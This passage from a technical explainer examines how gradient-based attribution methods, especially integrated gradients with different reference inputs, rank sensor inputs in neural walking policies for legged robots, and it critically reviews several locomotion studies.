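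Each of these rankings is correct for its own comparison. The standing pose is the right reference for explaining why the target differs from its value at rest, and the stride average is the right one for explaining why it differs from its usual value during walking. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from climate science in which Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures, and explained its prediction for 2022. With a reference of 0 °C everywhere, the scores were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the reference, the scores highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With the projected map for 2025 as the reference, all the scores were small.

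Integrated gradients also gives a score of zero to any input that equals its reference value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is zero. That reading would be fatal, but with an all-zero reference input it gets a score of zero when a model predicts danger. The same problem arises when a robot has walked into an obstacle and stopped. Suppose its policy adds 0.4 × (commanded velocity − measured velocity) to a hip target, and the command is 0.5 metres a second. The policy adds 0.2 radians because the robot isn't moving. With an all-zero reference, integrated gradients attributes the whole 0.2 to the command and nothing to the measured velocity. If the reference is steady walking at 0.5 metres a second, it attributes the whole 0.2 to the measured velocity instead.

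### The search for a neutral reference

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral reference input that gives an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. A black image comes fairly close to this for a classifier. But a robot always has some posture, and a zero output is still a command. If the targets are relative to the normal stance, a zero output commands the joints to hold that stance, so a standing pose is a reasonable candidate. However, the 12 outputs will rarely all be near zero in that pose. The analyst should report their values, because the scores explain only how the outputs differ from them.

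Sturmfels and colleagues tried several replacements for the black image, including a blurred copy of the image, random noise, the most distant valid image and samples from the training data. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the network's output fell. Training samples and uniform noise outperformed most of the alternatives, but the researchers did not name a best choice, and *IG2* (2024) still found no consensus. Most of these options do not suit robots. Blurring relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, but neighbouring entries in a list of joint readings need not be, and setting each joint to an independent random value describes a contorted robot. The remaining option is to sample visited states, which takes more computation because expected gradients, which uses such samples, converges more slowly than integrated gradients.

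*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), a study in particle physics, similarly requires the reference input to come from the data distribution and to make physical sense. An all-zero vector generally matches no physical object in that setting. *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference by the network's predictive distribution rather than choosing it in input space. This suits a classifier, which can be undecided between classes, but a deployed walking policy always issues a definite command.

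Reference inputs taken from a recording of the robot can come from the whole stride or only from the same gait phase in other strides. If they come from the whole stride, the attributions explain how the present moment differs from the rest of the stride, and much of that difference is the normal motion of the legs. If they come from the same phase, the attributions explain what is unusual about this stride, which is more useful after a stumble. However, a phase signal then scores about zero even if the policy relies on it heavily, because it equals its reference value.

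### Observations that no robot can produce

Zero is a natural reference value for body velocity, because it means that the robot is standing still. But the gravity direction is a vector of length one, (0, 0, −1) for a level robot, so no posture produces (0, 0, 0). Some policies also receive the sine and cosine of the gait phase, which cannot both be zero because their squares always add up to one. The knees of the Unitree A1, the quadruped that Yu and colleagues studied, bend only between 52.5 and 154.5 degrees, which rules out an absolute knee angle of zero. If a policy receives joint angles relative to the normal stance, an all-zero observation describes a robot in that stance with its motors off, all four feet off the ground and no direction of gravity.

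During ordinary walking, the vertical component of gravity stays close to −1, so a network can use it as a constant offset. If its weight for one joint's target angle is −0.3, it adds about 0.3 radians at every step. With an all-zero reference, the gravity input's score includes this offset, but with a level standing pose as the reference, its score is close to zero.

The stride average is also often a state the robot cannot be in. The sine and cosine of the phase each average to zero over a full cycle. The joint velocities in a steady gait do too, because every joint returns to where it started, so the average observation describes a robot that moves forward while its joints stay still. Higgs and colleagues warn of the same problem for a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. The system never visits the all-zero state. Normalising the inputs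 turns zero into the average state, which may not be realisable either, so the all-zero and average references are the same for a policy with inputs normalised in this way.

A standing pose can serve as the reference input if its values are consistent with one another. An analyst should record it from a robot standing still, because a standing robot's motors apply torque and its previous action is generally not zero. The analyst still has to choose an arbitrary value for the phase signal.

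Even if both ends of the path are possible observations, the points between them may not be. A straight line between two points on a circle passes inside the circle. Halfway between two gait phases a quarter of a cycle apart, the phase vector has length 0.71 instead of 1, and halfway between opposite phases it has length zero. This matters less for the gravity vector during walking, since the midpoint between a level body and one tilted by ten degrees has length 0.996. But when a robot has fallen on its back, gravity points the opposite way relative to its body, and the line from the upright pose passes through zero.

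Training shapes the network's behaviour only on the observations it meets. Elsewhere, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, nothing in the data constrains the gradients. To see how much this can matter, let x be the forward component of gravity and z the vertical one, for a robot that tilts only forwards and backwards, so that x² + z² = 1. Policy A outputs x. Policy B outputs x + 0.2 (1 − x² − z²). The bracket is zero in every orientation the robot can have, so the two policies always issue the same commands. With x = 0.1 and z = −0.995, the integrated gradients are:

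| Policy | Reference input (x, z) | Forward component | Vertical component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All zeros (0, 0) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| B | All zeros (0, 0) | 0.098 | −0.198 | −0.100 |
| A | Level body (0, −1) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| B | Level body (0, −1) | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

With the all-zero reference, the vertical component ranks first for policy B only because of how the policy would respond to inputs that match no real orientation. Using a level body as the reference almost removes the difference, because the path stays close to real orientations.

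Another remedy is to change the path. Kim and colleagues describe methods that use a separately trained generative model to keep the path close to the data. Gravity and phase do not need such a model, because the analyst can rotate each vector from its reference direction to its actual direction while keeping its length at one. Completeness still holds along this path, and because the path does not depend on the network, all 12 outputs can share it and the conversion from targets to torques still works. The results that single out the straight line no longer apply, but avoiding impossible observations seems more important.

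The straight path preserves any linear relation that holds at both ends, such as the one between a joint speed and the two stored angles the robot calculates it from. Methods that replace one input at a time can break these relations. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) note in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that filling in some components of a robot's state independently of the others can violate kinematic or physical constraints.

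### Joint targets or torques

The output to explain could be the joint-position target, which the network produces, or the torque, which moves the robot. Take a joint with a stiffness Kp of 100 newton-metres per radian, the value that Yu and colleagues used, and ignore any filtering of the target. Suppose the target changes by 0.9 radians per radian of measured joint angle and by 0.2 radians per radian of body roll. The low-level law subtracts the measured angle from the target, so the slopes for the torque are:

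joint angle: 100 × (0.9 − 1) = −10 newton-metres per radian

body roll: 100 × 0.2 = +20 newton-metres per radian

The joint angle affects the target more than roll does, but this order reverses for the torque. Integrated gradients gives the same rankings. If both readings are 0.1 radians above their reference values, it assigns 0.09 radians of the change in the target to the joint angle and 0.02 radians to roll. For the torque, it assigns −1 newton-metre to the joint angle and +2 newton-metres to roll.

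The network moves the target along with the joint, which cancels nine-tenths of the stiffness that the low-level law would give the joint. The joint angle therefore scores high for the target because the network is making the joint less stiff. A slope near 1 is plausible, since Yu and colleagues' training penalises the distance between the targets and the measured angles. With a slope of 0.2 for roll, the two rankings disagree whenever the slope for the joint angle is between 0.8 and 1.2, or between −0.2 and 0.2.

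Target attributions are the right choice for studying what the network has learned, but an engineer needs torque attributions to predict how the robot will react to a push.

The scale of the outputs matters when the analyst combines attributions for several joints. The A1 policy's raw outputs run from −1 to 1 and are scaled to each joint's range, which is 300 degrees for hip pitch but only 92 for hip roll. One unit of raw output is therefore 150 degrees of hip pitch or 46 degrees of hip roll. If one sensor contributes 0.02 to the raw hip-pitch output and another contributes 0.05 to the raw hip-roll output, the second sensor looks more important. Converted to degrees, the contributions are 3.0 and 2.3, so the first sensor looks more important.

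Adding signed scores across joints can hide an input completely. If a roll to the left raises a joint target on the left side by 0.2 radians and lowers the matching one on the right by 0.2, the signed sum is zero, while the absolute values add up to 0.4. Adding the outputs before a single backward pass saves computation, but it gives the signed sum and so can hide inputs in the same way. Absolute sums lose information too, because they don't show which outputs an input affects. In Higgs and colleagues' forecasting network, the input y had the highest total score under integrated gradients, largely because of its influence on just one of the three outputs.

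### Units

Suppose a hip target changes by 0.2 radians for each radian of body roll and by 0.05 radians for each metre per second of sideways velocity, so roll has the larger gradient. If the policy receives roll in degrees, with its weights adjusted to give the same commands, the gradient for roll falls to 0.0035 and sideways velocity has the larger gradient.

With integrated gradients and a reference of zero, a roll of 0.1 radians scores 0.02 radians whether the input is in radians or degrees (5.7 degrees). A reference input other than zero needs to be converted too. In the knee example above, the knee angle scored 0.10 with the standing pose as the reference. If someone converts the observation to degrees but leaves the reference at 1.4, the score rises to 0.79.

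Plain gradients become comparable if the analyst multiplies each one by the standard deviation of its input during normal walking. If roll typically varies by 0.03 radians and sideways velocity by 0.2 metres a second, the products are 0.006 and 0.010, and velocity ranks first whatever units the inputs use. For a linear policy, this product equals the root-mean-square of the integrated gradients when the average state is the reference. The ranking still depends on the recording, since the robot rolls more on a rougher floor and roll then ranks higher.

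### One number per sensor

The usual way to summarize the scores from a whole recording is to average their absolute values and rank the inputs by the result. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) call such rankings makeshift because the underlying methods were designed to explain single predictions, not a whole model.

Keeping the signs is not a good alternative when averaging over time. An input that raises a target by 0.3 radians for half the stride and lowers it by 0.3 radians for the other half has an average contribution of zero, so it would rank below an input that contributes a constant 0.01 radians. If the policy is linear and the reference input is the stride average, every input's signed contributions average exactly zero over that stride.

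Absolute values have the opposite fault, because they count contributions that cancel. In an earlier example, a policy estimated a joint's speed from two stored angles, whose scores were 26 and −25. Their absolute values add up to 51, although the estimate is 1 radian per second. Adding the signed scores within a sensor group, for one output at one moment, and then taking the absolute value gives 1. By completeness, the signed sum is the group's share of the change in the output.

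Dropping the signs can also make different methods look more alike than they are. Higgs and colleagues compared attributions at 500 states of the Lorenz-63 system. Saliency's correlations with gradient times input and related methods were between −0.08 and 0.02 when they kept the signs, but reached 0.35 when they dropped them.

Groups of different sizes raise another question. Suppose each of 12 joint angles scores 0.05 and each of three gravity components scores 0.08:

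| Group | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 12 × 0.05 = 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Gravity direction | 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 | 0.08 |

The joint angles rank first by sum, but gravity ranks first by average. The sum measures what the whole group contributes, which is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to fit a sensor. The average measures the contribution of a typical number in the group, so it depends on how the designer encoded the information. For example, if a policy uses body height, with a score of 0.09, but ignores the two horizontal coordinates it also receives, the average for body position is 0.03. Removing those two coordinates would triple the average without changing the policy's commands.

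Grouping by physical device also makes sense for choosing hardware. The gravity direction and angular velocity both come from the inertial measurement unit, so an engineer cannot save money by removing only one.

Averaging over time favours readings that matter a little at every step. A foot-contact signal that scores 0.9 at one step in 100 and zero otherwise averages 0.009, well below a joint angle that always scores 0.05. Yet the robot may trip at that one step. Taking the maximum would rank the foot contact first, but a single noisy step can then decide the ranking. When Yu and colleagues switched from the mean to the maximum, gravity moved above the joint angles, although the same readings stayed at the top. Reporting scores separately for each gait phase avoids choosing between the two summaries.

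### Sensors that overlap

Policies A and B are one case of a general problem. Suppose some of the inputs always satisfy a relation c(x) = 0, because of geometry or because two sensors measure the same thing. Adding λc(x) to the policy's output, for any constant λ, never changes the commands the robot receives, but it adds λ∇c(x) to the gradient. The robot's behaviour therefore determines the gradient only along directions in which the observation can vary. The gradient's other components depend on incidental details of training, such as the network's initial weights.

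If the reference input x′ also satisfies the relation, this ambiguity does not affect the combined score of the inputs in the relation for each output. By linearity, the extra term adds λ times its own integrated gradients to the scores, and by completeness these additions sum to λ (c(x) − c(x′)), which is zero in this case. Only the division of the score among those inputs can change. With an impossible reference, the combined score can change too, as it did for policy B, where it went from 0.100 to −0.100. This is probably the strongest reason for using a reference input that the robot can produce.

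Readings from different sensors are often related, which can make attributions ambiguous. While a foot stays on the ground without slipping, a leg 0.3 metres long that swings backwards at 2 radians a second carries the body forwards at about 0.6 metres a second. One policy might add 0.4 times the body velocity to a joint target, and another might add 0.12 times the hip's angular speed, so both add 0.24 radians. With a standing pose as the reference, the attribution method assigns all of this change to body velocity for the first policy and to the hip's angular speed for the second. The two policies behave differently only when the foot slips or leaves the ground, so training on slippery floors should reduce the ambiguity.

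*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) found a related problem in a reinforcement learning experiment. The observations included distractors, which moved together with the real state variables but did not respond to the agent's actions. The researchers trained a network to predict the next state and used its gradients with respect to the actions to pick the variables the agent controls, but about half of the variables picked were distractors.

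How sampling methods divide the credit depends on how they fill in missing inputs. Shapley values average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added, so the inputs not yet added need stand-in values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, distinguish between taking these values from one reference input and from a random sample of reference inputs. Both rules ignore what the known inputs reveal about the missing ones, while a conditional rule uses that information. The policy described earlier outputs the first of two identical readings, v, and ignores the second. If v averages zero, a reference of zero gives the first sensor all the credit, but the conditional rule gives each sensor v/2, because either reading is enough to predict the output.

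Researchers disagree about whether the unconditional or the conditional rule is better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the unconditional rule for almost all purposes, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the unconditional rule evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. For debugging a policy, the unconditional rule seems preferable, since an engineer needs to know that the network ignores the second sensor and will fail if the first one breaks. The conditional rule is also hard to apply to a robot because, as Li and colleagues note, the conditional distributions are difficult to model in high dimensions and take a lot of computation to estimate during operation.

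Removing overlapping inputs before training avoids some of the ambiguity. Higgs and colleagues describe a model of monsoon storms for which Hunt and Turner removed variables until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. For a quadruped, a rule this strict could remove readings that the robot needs when the usual correlations no longer hold, such as when a foot slips. Removing inputs also requires training a new policy. For an existing policy, the analyst can instead report one combined score for a set of overlapping sensors, but this score doesn't rank the sensors within the set.

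## Attributions recorded while robots walk

An attribution explains a single control step, but an analyst can compute one at every control step as the robot walks and compare the scores with what the robot is doing. Yu and colleagues did this for trotting, bounding and balance recovery. The analysis requires no retraining and does not disturb the robot. It can show, for example, whether a stumble changes which sensor readings most affect the commands.

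### A collision in the robot's memory

Lee and colleagues published an ANYmal policy in 2020 that lifts a foot higher after the foot catches on a step. They used saliency to look for the readings that trigger this reflex. The policy receives its current observation and a memory of earlier measurements, spaced 20 milliseconds apart. Each measurement has 60 numbers, including joint angles, joint velocities and the direction of gravity. The deployed version stores 100 measurements, or two seconds of walking.

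Let Hᵢⱼ be number j in stored measurement i, and let h be the height command for one foot. The saliency of measurement i is the sum of the absolute gradients over all its numbers:

Mᵢ = Σⱼ |∂h/∂Hᵢⱼ|

Lee and colleagues chose the height command to explain the change in foot clearance. The score therefore leaves out the foot's horizontal position and the leg's stepping frequency, which the policy also controls. It also adds up gradients in different units, but because the mixture is the same for every measurement, comparing scores between moments is safer than comparing them between sensors.

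The left front foot hit the step about 2.1 seconds into the recording. As the robot then stepped up, saliency stayed high for the measurements from the collision. Lee and colleagues compared this with saliency on flat ground at similar gait phases, which helps rule out the stride's ordinary rhythm as the explanation. They also separated the saliency at 3.4 seconds by input, and the left front leg's joint readings from the collision stood out. Those readings were then 1.3 seconds old, about one and a half strides at the robot's base stepping frequency.

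This result comes from only one encounter with one step. Saliency also does not show how much of the extra height the collision readings account for, or whether they raised or lowered the command. Integrated gradients could show both if the reference input were a flat-ground stride at the same gait phase.

The saliency map also covers only the memory. The current observation, which includes the two previous foot targets and joint readings from 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier, reaches the last layers of the network by a separate route. The map therefore cannot show whether the old collision affects the command more than the robot's present posture does.

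Lee and colleagues have other evidence that memory matters. They trained policies with memories of different lengths, five times each, and ran 100 trials per test. Policies with longer memories climbed higher steps, and those with short memories failed especially often when the hind legs reached the step. Memory length made little difference on smooth slopes. When a sideways force of 50 newtons pushed the body for five seconds, the policy with a two-second memory strayed 35.5% less than the one with a single stored measurement.

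They also trained a second network to reconstruct the terrain from the policy's internal signals. After the collision, its estimate of the ground height in front of the robot rose, so those signals contained information about the step. But neither experiment isolates the role of the joint readings taken during the impact, because shortening the memory removes everything that happened earlier, and the terrain estimate could depend on any of the stored measurements.

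### The newest observation and the older ones

*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) includes a saliency map that covers the current observation. The robot is Cassie, a biped 1.1 metres tall with ten motors. The policy sets joint-position targets 33 times a second. Its inputs are a command, a preview of the motion to imitate, a short history of four time steps and a long history of two seconds. An encoder compresses the long history into a list of numbers, which is passed to the main network.

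The researchers recorded saliency for 15 seconds while the simulated robot walked at 0.6 metres a second. From 8 to 11 seconds, a force of 30 newtons pushed the body backwards. They also recorded saliency for a running robot as it was pushed. In both recordings the short history had high saliency, and the newest observation had the highest. During the push, different numbers in the encoded long history became prominent. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the policy uses the long history to adjust its commands.

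It is reasonable to compare newer and older readings within the short history because they have the same units. Comparing the short history with the encoded long history is much weaker, because the encoder's outputs have no natural scale, and rescaling them would change the long history's saliency without changing the robot's commands. The newest observation also enters the network twice, directly and as part of the long history, but the map measures only its direct effect. Differentiating through the encoder to the original readings, as Lee and colleagues did, would solve both problems and give each past moment its own score.

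The researchers also trained policies without one of the two histories, and removing either one worsened both learning and transfer to the real robot. Removing the short history had this effect even when the main network still received the newest observation directly, so the older readings in that history improved the policy despite their lower saliency. A designer who had used the saliency map to choose inputs might have dropped them. For a running policy, learning improved as the long history grew from one second to three, but extending it to four brought no further improvement.

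### From flat ground to stairs

Kim, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control*, also worked with Cassie and compared attributions on different terrains. Their policy outputs the three coordinates of the next foothold 40 times a second, and a separate model-based controller calculates the torques that move the foot there.

The policy receives the commanded velocity, a map of ground heights from a depth camera, and a simplified body state of four numbers. Two give the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, and two give its angular momentum about the standing foot, divided by its mass. All four come from a model that treats the robot as a point mass on a massless leg. One version of the policy also receives the joint positions.

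For that version, Kim and colleagues computed both saliency and integrated gradients on flat ground, a slope and stairs. On harder terrain, the joint positions had more influence and the simplified body state had less. They plot this result without numerical totals and do not give the reference input for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients could rise on stairs merely because the legs bend further from their reference positions, but saliency does not include that distance, so the agreement between the two methods suggests that the planned footholds also became more sensitive to the joint positions.

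A separate test seems to support this finding. Over 200 simulated episodes on stairs for each policy, the policy with joint positions climbed an average of 10.0 stairs before failing, while the policy without them climbed 6.5. An episode ended if the robot fell, hit a stair hard or drifted far to the side. On the physical robot, the policy with joint positions reached four steps in its best attempt, and the other reached two.

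Other results from the same study fit the attributions less neatly. The table gives the mean squared error in velocity and the share of episodes in which the robot stayed up for 15 seconds, at a medium friction of 0.8:

| Terrain | Error without joint positions (m²/s²) | Error with joint positions (m²/s²) | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, up | 0.0514 | 0.0209 | 88% | 88.5% |
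| Stairs, down | 0.0351 | 0.0247 | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| Slope, up | 0.0153 | 0.0064 | 100% | 100% |
| Slope, down | 0.0323 | 0.0104 | 100% | 99% |

When the robot walked uphill, joint positions cut the velocity error by nearly 60% on both stairs and slopes. Downhill, they helped more on slopes than on stairs. Success rates barely changed. If the attributions measured how useful joint positions are, we would expect the benefit to be clearly larger on stairs, but it is larger there in only some of the tests.

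This mismatch is understandable because Kim and colleagues trained the two policies separately, so the comparison shows what joint positions add during training, not how much the finished policy depends on them. The two sets of inputs also overlap, because the simplified body state is estimated using the joint encoders. Some of the shift in the attributions could therefore come from the network dividing its reliance differently between two sources of the same information.

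The attributions also explain only where the policy places the foot. The low-level controller uses joint readings of its own to calculate torques, so a low score on flat ground does not mean that Cassie could walk there without joint sensors.

### Scores for each gait phase

Researchers can sometimes predict from physics when a sensor should matter. When all four of a robot's feet are off the ground, its leg movements no longer show how fast its body is moving, so a network that estimates this velocity should rely more on the accelerometer. *GAIT* (2026) trains such an estimator only on trotting, then tests it during pronking, a gait in which all four feet push off and land almost together. The network has attention weights, numbers that set how strongly each sensor's signal feeds into later layers.

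The accelerometer's attention weight rose during flight. In a random pair of moments, one from flight and one from ground contact, the flight moment has the higher weight about 97% of the time. This comparison is more convincing than judging a map by eye, because there is a physical reason to expect the pattern and the percentage measures how closely the recording matches it. However, attention weights are not gradients, and this network estimates velocity instead of controlling the robot.

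In September 2026, Tommaselli and colleagues similarly separated the Jacobians of walking policies for Spot by gait phase. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a policy responds. Two singular values in the proportions 0.5 and 0.5 give an effective rank of 2, while proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38.

They compared plain networks with SimBa, a design that normalises the observation and adds shortcut connections between layers. They counted states with at most one foot on the ground as swing and states with three or four feet down as stance. For each group, they averaged the Jacobians of 64 randomly chosen states, calculated the effective rank, and took the median over 1,000 such draws. Averaged over 15 policies of each design, the gap between swing and stance was 1.36 for SimBa and 0.11 for the plain networks, and every SimBa policy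 had a larger gap than every plain one. Network size does not seem to explain the difference, since the gaps were 1.32 and 0.14 for the two configurations closest in size.

Grouping states by the number of feet on the ground leaves out those with exactly two feet down, which make up much of a trot. The stance group also includes robots that are standing still, so the gap between the groups is partly due to the difference between moving and standing.

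The result depends on units as well:

| Units of the observation | SimBa gap | Plain network gap |
|---|---|---|
| Readings scaled by their standard deviations | 1.36 | 0.11 |
| Each network's own input units | 1.40 | −0.08 |
| Raw sensor units | 0.30 | −0.08 |

The difference between the designs is no longer statistically significant in raw units. Scaling the gradients by the standard deviations is the better choice, but another group that used raw gradients could have missed the effect.

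A larger gap does not always mean a better policy. Tommaselli and colleagues trained some policies with ten passes over each batch of experience instead of five, which is known to destabilise training. The plain networks then also developed a gap, but their gait did not improve.

The evidence linking these ranks to smooth motion is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Tommaselli and colleagues measured jitter, the percentage of joint-motion energy above 10 hertz, in ten other policies that they had trained in a different simulated environment for use on the physical robot. In simulation, the plain networks had 2.23 times as much jitter as SimBa, or 1.43 times as much when the smallest plain network was excluded. SimBa also had less jitter on the physical Spot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

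Across the ten policies, a higher overall rank went with less jitter (correlation −0.65). Within each design, the correlation was −0.10 for the plain networks and +0.40 for SimBa, so the overall figure mostly reflects the difference between the designs. Part of the difference in rank could come from the input units, which are normalised for SimBa and raw for the plain networks. The correlation also does not include the gap between swing and stance. An engineer could reasonably log the rank for each phase during training, as Tommaselli and colleagues recommend, but these results do not yet support using it to predict which policy will walk smoothly.

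Effective rank also cannot identify which sensor readings produce the policy's responses, because swapping the Jacobian's knee-angle and body-tilt columns would leave it unchanged. An engineer still needs the individual gradients for that.

### Phases defined by the motion

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, divided the stride into phases by clustering recorded states instead of counting feet on the ground. Their robot is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner with 17 sensor readings and six torques. They recorded 5,000 steps, projected the states onto a plane so that similar states lay close together, and grouped them into ten clusters. They chose ten because that number made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one.

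Most of these clusters lead to one particular successor more than 70% of the time, so they resemble the phases of a stride. The exception is phase 5, when the robot is in the air. It leads to phase 0 in 276 cases, completing a short cycle, and to phase 6 in 244 cases, adding another landing and jump.

The study includes maps of how much each reading contributes to each torque, but these are not attributions of the policy in the sense used so far. For each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted a simpler model that approximates a torque as a sum of separate functions, one for each reading:

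torque ≈ f₁(reading 1) + f₂(reading 2) + … + constant

They then averaged the absolute value of each term. This makes the contributions easy to read, but they describe the fitted model. Its R² ranged from 0.61, when the front leg lands, to 0.90 in phase 5, so at worst 39% of the variance in the torques is unexplained. Yasui and colleagues blame the poorer fits on sudden impact forces and argue that the model still captures which readings matter most.

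That argument is less secure when two readings rise and fall together during a phase. Both then predict the torque equally well, so the fitted model can attribute the torque to a reading that the policy ignores. Using the policy's own gradients would avoid this error, and they would be easy to compute here because the policy is an ordinary neural network.

To explain the branch at phase 5, Yasui and colleagues fitted separate models to the states that led to phase 0 and those that led to phase 6. The body's pitching speed contributed much more to the torques in the states that led to phase 6. They conclude that the policy switches between the two cycles according to this speed. They add that averaging over a whole episode would probably have hidden the effect, because pitching speed matters only briefly. This is a good reason to compute attributions separately for each phase.

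But there is a simpler explanation for the branch. The robot leans further back when it goes on to phase 6, and a body already rotating quickly may end up in that posture whatever torques the policy commands. Pitching speed would then predict the branch even if the policy did not use it to choose the branch. Sorting the states by what happened next cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The clustering could also have partly caused the branch. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), a follow-up on three simulated robots, points out that clusters based only on the state can merge steps that look similar but lead to different motions. The researchers therefore added the action, the next state and the next action to the clustering, and scored the result by how often the robot leaves its current cluster and how consistently it moves to the same next one. The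 score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for the four-legged Ant, from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah, and from 0.007 to 0.023 for the two-legged Walker2D.

Some of this improvement is automatic, because a cluster that contains information about the next state makes the next cluster easier to predict. The very low score for Walker2D is also hard to interpret, because a low score can mean long phases as well as irregular ones. Under the paper's formula, a phase that always lasts ten steps and is always followed by the same phase scores only 0.01, because the robot stays in it at nine of the ten steps.

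The follow-up computes no attributions, and the researchers leave explaining the decisions within each phase to future work. An analyst could still use its clusters for attribution by averaging the policy's own gradients over each one. This would divide the stride more finely than the two groups that Tommaselli and colleagues used.

### Whether the highlighted input caused the behaviour

A gradient describes a causal effect inside the network, but researchers usually want to know whether the robot would have behaved differently without a particular sensor reading. A recording cannot show this because it contains only what happened with that reading present.

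Suppose a policy raises a foot by an extra 10 × max(c, p) centimetres, where c is a stored trace of a collision and p measures how far the body has pitched up. After the robot hits a step, c is 1.0 and p is 0.9. Saliency is 10 for the collision and zero for the pitch. Integrated gradients with a reference input of zero also attributes all 10 centimetres to the collision. But if we set c to zero, the pitch still raises the foot by an extra 9 centimetres. The robot would probably clear the step without the collision trace, even though both attributions describe the formula correctly.

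The experiments that accompany these recordings do not rule out such backups. Lee and colleagues shortened the memory, the 2024 Cassie study removed one of the histories, and Kim and colleagues removed the joint positions, but all of them trained a new policy for each change. A new policy can learn to use other signals, so its performance does not show what the original policy relied on.

A more direct test would change the readings a trained policy receives. For ANYmal, an experimenter could repeat the collision in simulation and replace the left front leg's stored joint readings from the impact with readings from flat ground at the same gait phase. If the foot still rose as high, those readings would not be necessary for the reflex. For HalfCheetah, the experimenter could alter only the pitching speed the policy receives in phase 5 and count how often the robot still goes on to phase 6.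 If the proportion stayed the same, the body's momentum would explain the branch better than the policy's response to pitching speed.

The replacement readings would have to agree with the ones around them. Otherwise, if the robot fell, the cause might be the contradiction between readings rather than the loss of the original ones.

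## Ranking sensors and retraining with the top-ranked ones

An engineer who has ranked a policy's inputs can test the ranking by training a new policy that receives only the top-ranked inputs. Yu and colleagues ranked inputs and retrained in this way for a simulated quadruped, and published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2023. They argue that ranking the inputs of a single policy saves training, because comparing every combination of their nine groups of inputs directly would take 511 training runs.

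### From 64 inputs to nine percentages

The robot is the Unitree A1. The skills are balance recovery (standing up after a fall), trotting, and bounding, a gait in which the front feet land together, then the hind feet. Each policy is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units that outputs 12 joint-position targets 25 times a second. Yu and colleagues gave it 64 inputs. The last column of the table lists the skills for which they eventually counted each group as a key input.

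| Group | Numbers | Source on a real robot | Key input for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 12 | Motor encoders | All three skills |
| Gravity direction | 3 | Inertial measurement unit | All three skills |
| Linear velocity of the body | 3 | Estimate from leg motion and acceleration | Trotting, bounding |
| Angular velocity of the body | 3 | Inertial measurement unit | Bounding |
| Foot positions | 12 | Calculation from joint positions | None |
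| Body position | 3 | Estimate from camera and inertial measurement unit | None |
| Foot contacts | 4 | Force sensors in the feet | None |
| Joint torques | 12 | Torque sensors | None |
| Joint velocities | 12 | Motor encoders | None |

The trotting and bounding policies also receive the sine and cosine of the gait phase, which the ranking leaves out.

At each control step, Yu and colleagues calculate integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input and 25 points on the line. For input i at step t, they add up the absolute values over the 12 targets:

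G(i, t) = Σⱼ |IGⱼᵢ(t)|

They then calculate ε, the average of G over all inputs and all steps of the recording. They subtract it from every score and replace negative results with zero:

S(i, t) = max(G(i, t) − ε, 0)

The saliency maps show each S divided by the largest S, so their values run from 0 to 1. For the ranking, these values are summed over time for each input, averaged within each group, and divided by the sum of the nine group averages, which gives a percentage for each group. Dividing by the largest S doesn't affect the percentages because it cancels out in the last step.

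### Four groups with 80% of the importance

Joint positions, gravity direction, linear velocity and angular velocity together account for about 80% of the total importance. If all nine groups scored equally, any four would account for 44%.

The highest-scoring sensor group changes during a motion. Gravity direction scores highest while the robot rolls off its back, and joint positions score highest while it stands up. In trotting and bounding, joint positions and linear velocity alternate as the highest-scoring group within each stride. Among the joints, the rear hip-pitch angles score high in trotting, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the rear legs' larger share of the propulsion. In bounding, the front knees outrank the rear knees, which they attribute to the front knees absorbing the landing.

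The ranking varied only slightly over twelve trials per skill. For trotting and bounding, each trial used a separately trained policy. For balance recovery, the twelve trials came from only four independently trained policies, each tested with the robot standing up from its back, its left side and its right side.

Yu and colleagues also trained new trotting and bounding policies on a floor of 4,096 blocks with random heights of up to 3 cm, and at stride frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 hertz. The key groups stayed the same in each case. Foot contact still ranked low when they replaced the contact signal with the measured contact force. At 5 hertz, a filter with a 4-hertz cut-off passes only about 62% of the amplitude of the network's targets, so the targets that reach the joints differ considerably from the ones the network produces. The researchers acknowledge that the attributions cover the unfiltered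 targets.

Another recovery policy received both current readings and readings from 0.16 and 0.32 seconds earlier. The current readings scored much higher, and the same groups ranked highest among the old readings. Old readings may matter less here because the A1 policy receives its exact body velocity from the simulator and has no steps to remember. In the ANYmal policy of Lee and colleagues, by contrast, collision readings still affected foot height 1.3 seconds later.

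These checks make it unlikely that the ranking is an accident of one training run. However, they all use the same formula and robot, so any bias in the formula would appear in every trial.

### The phase signal

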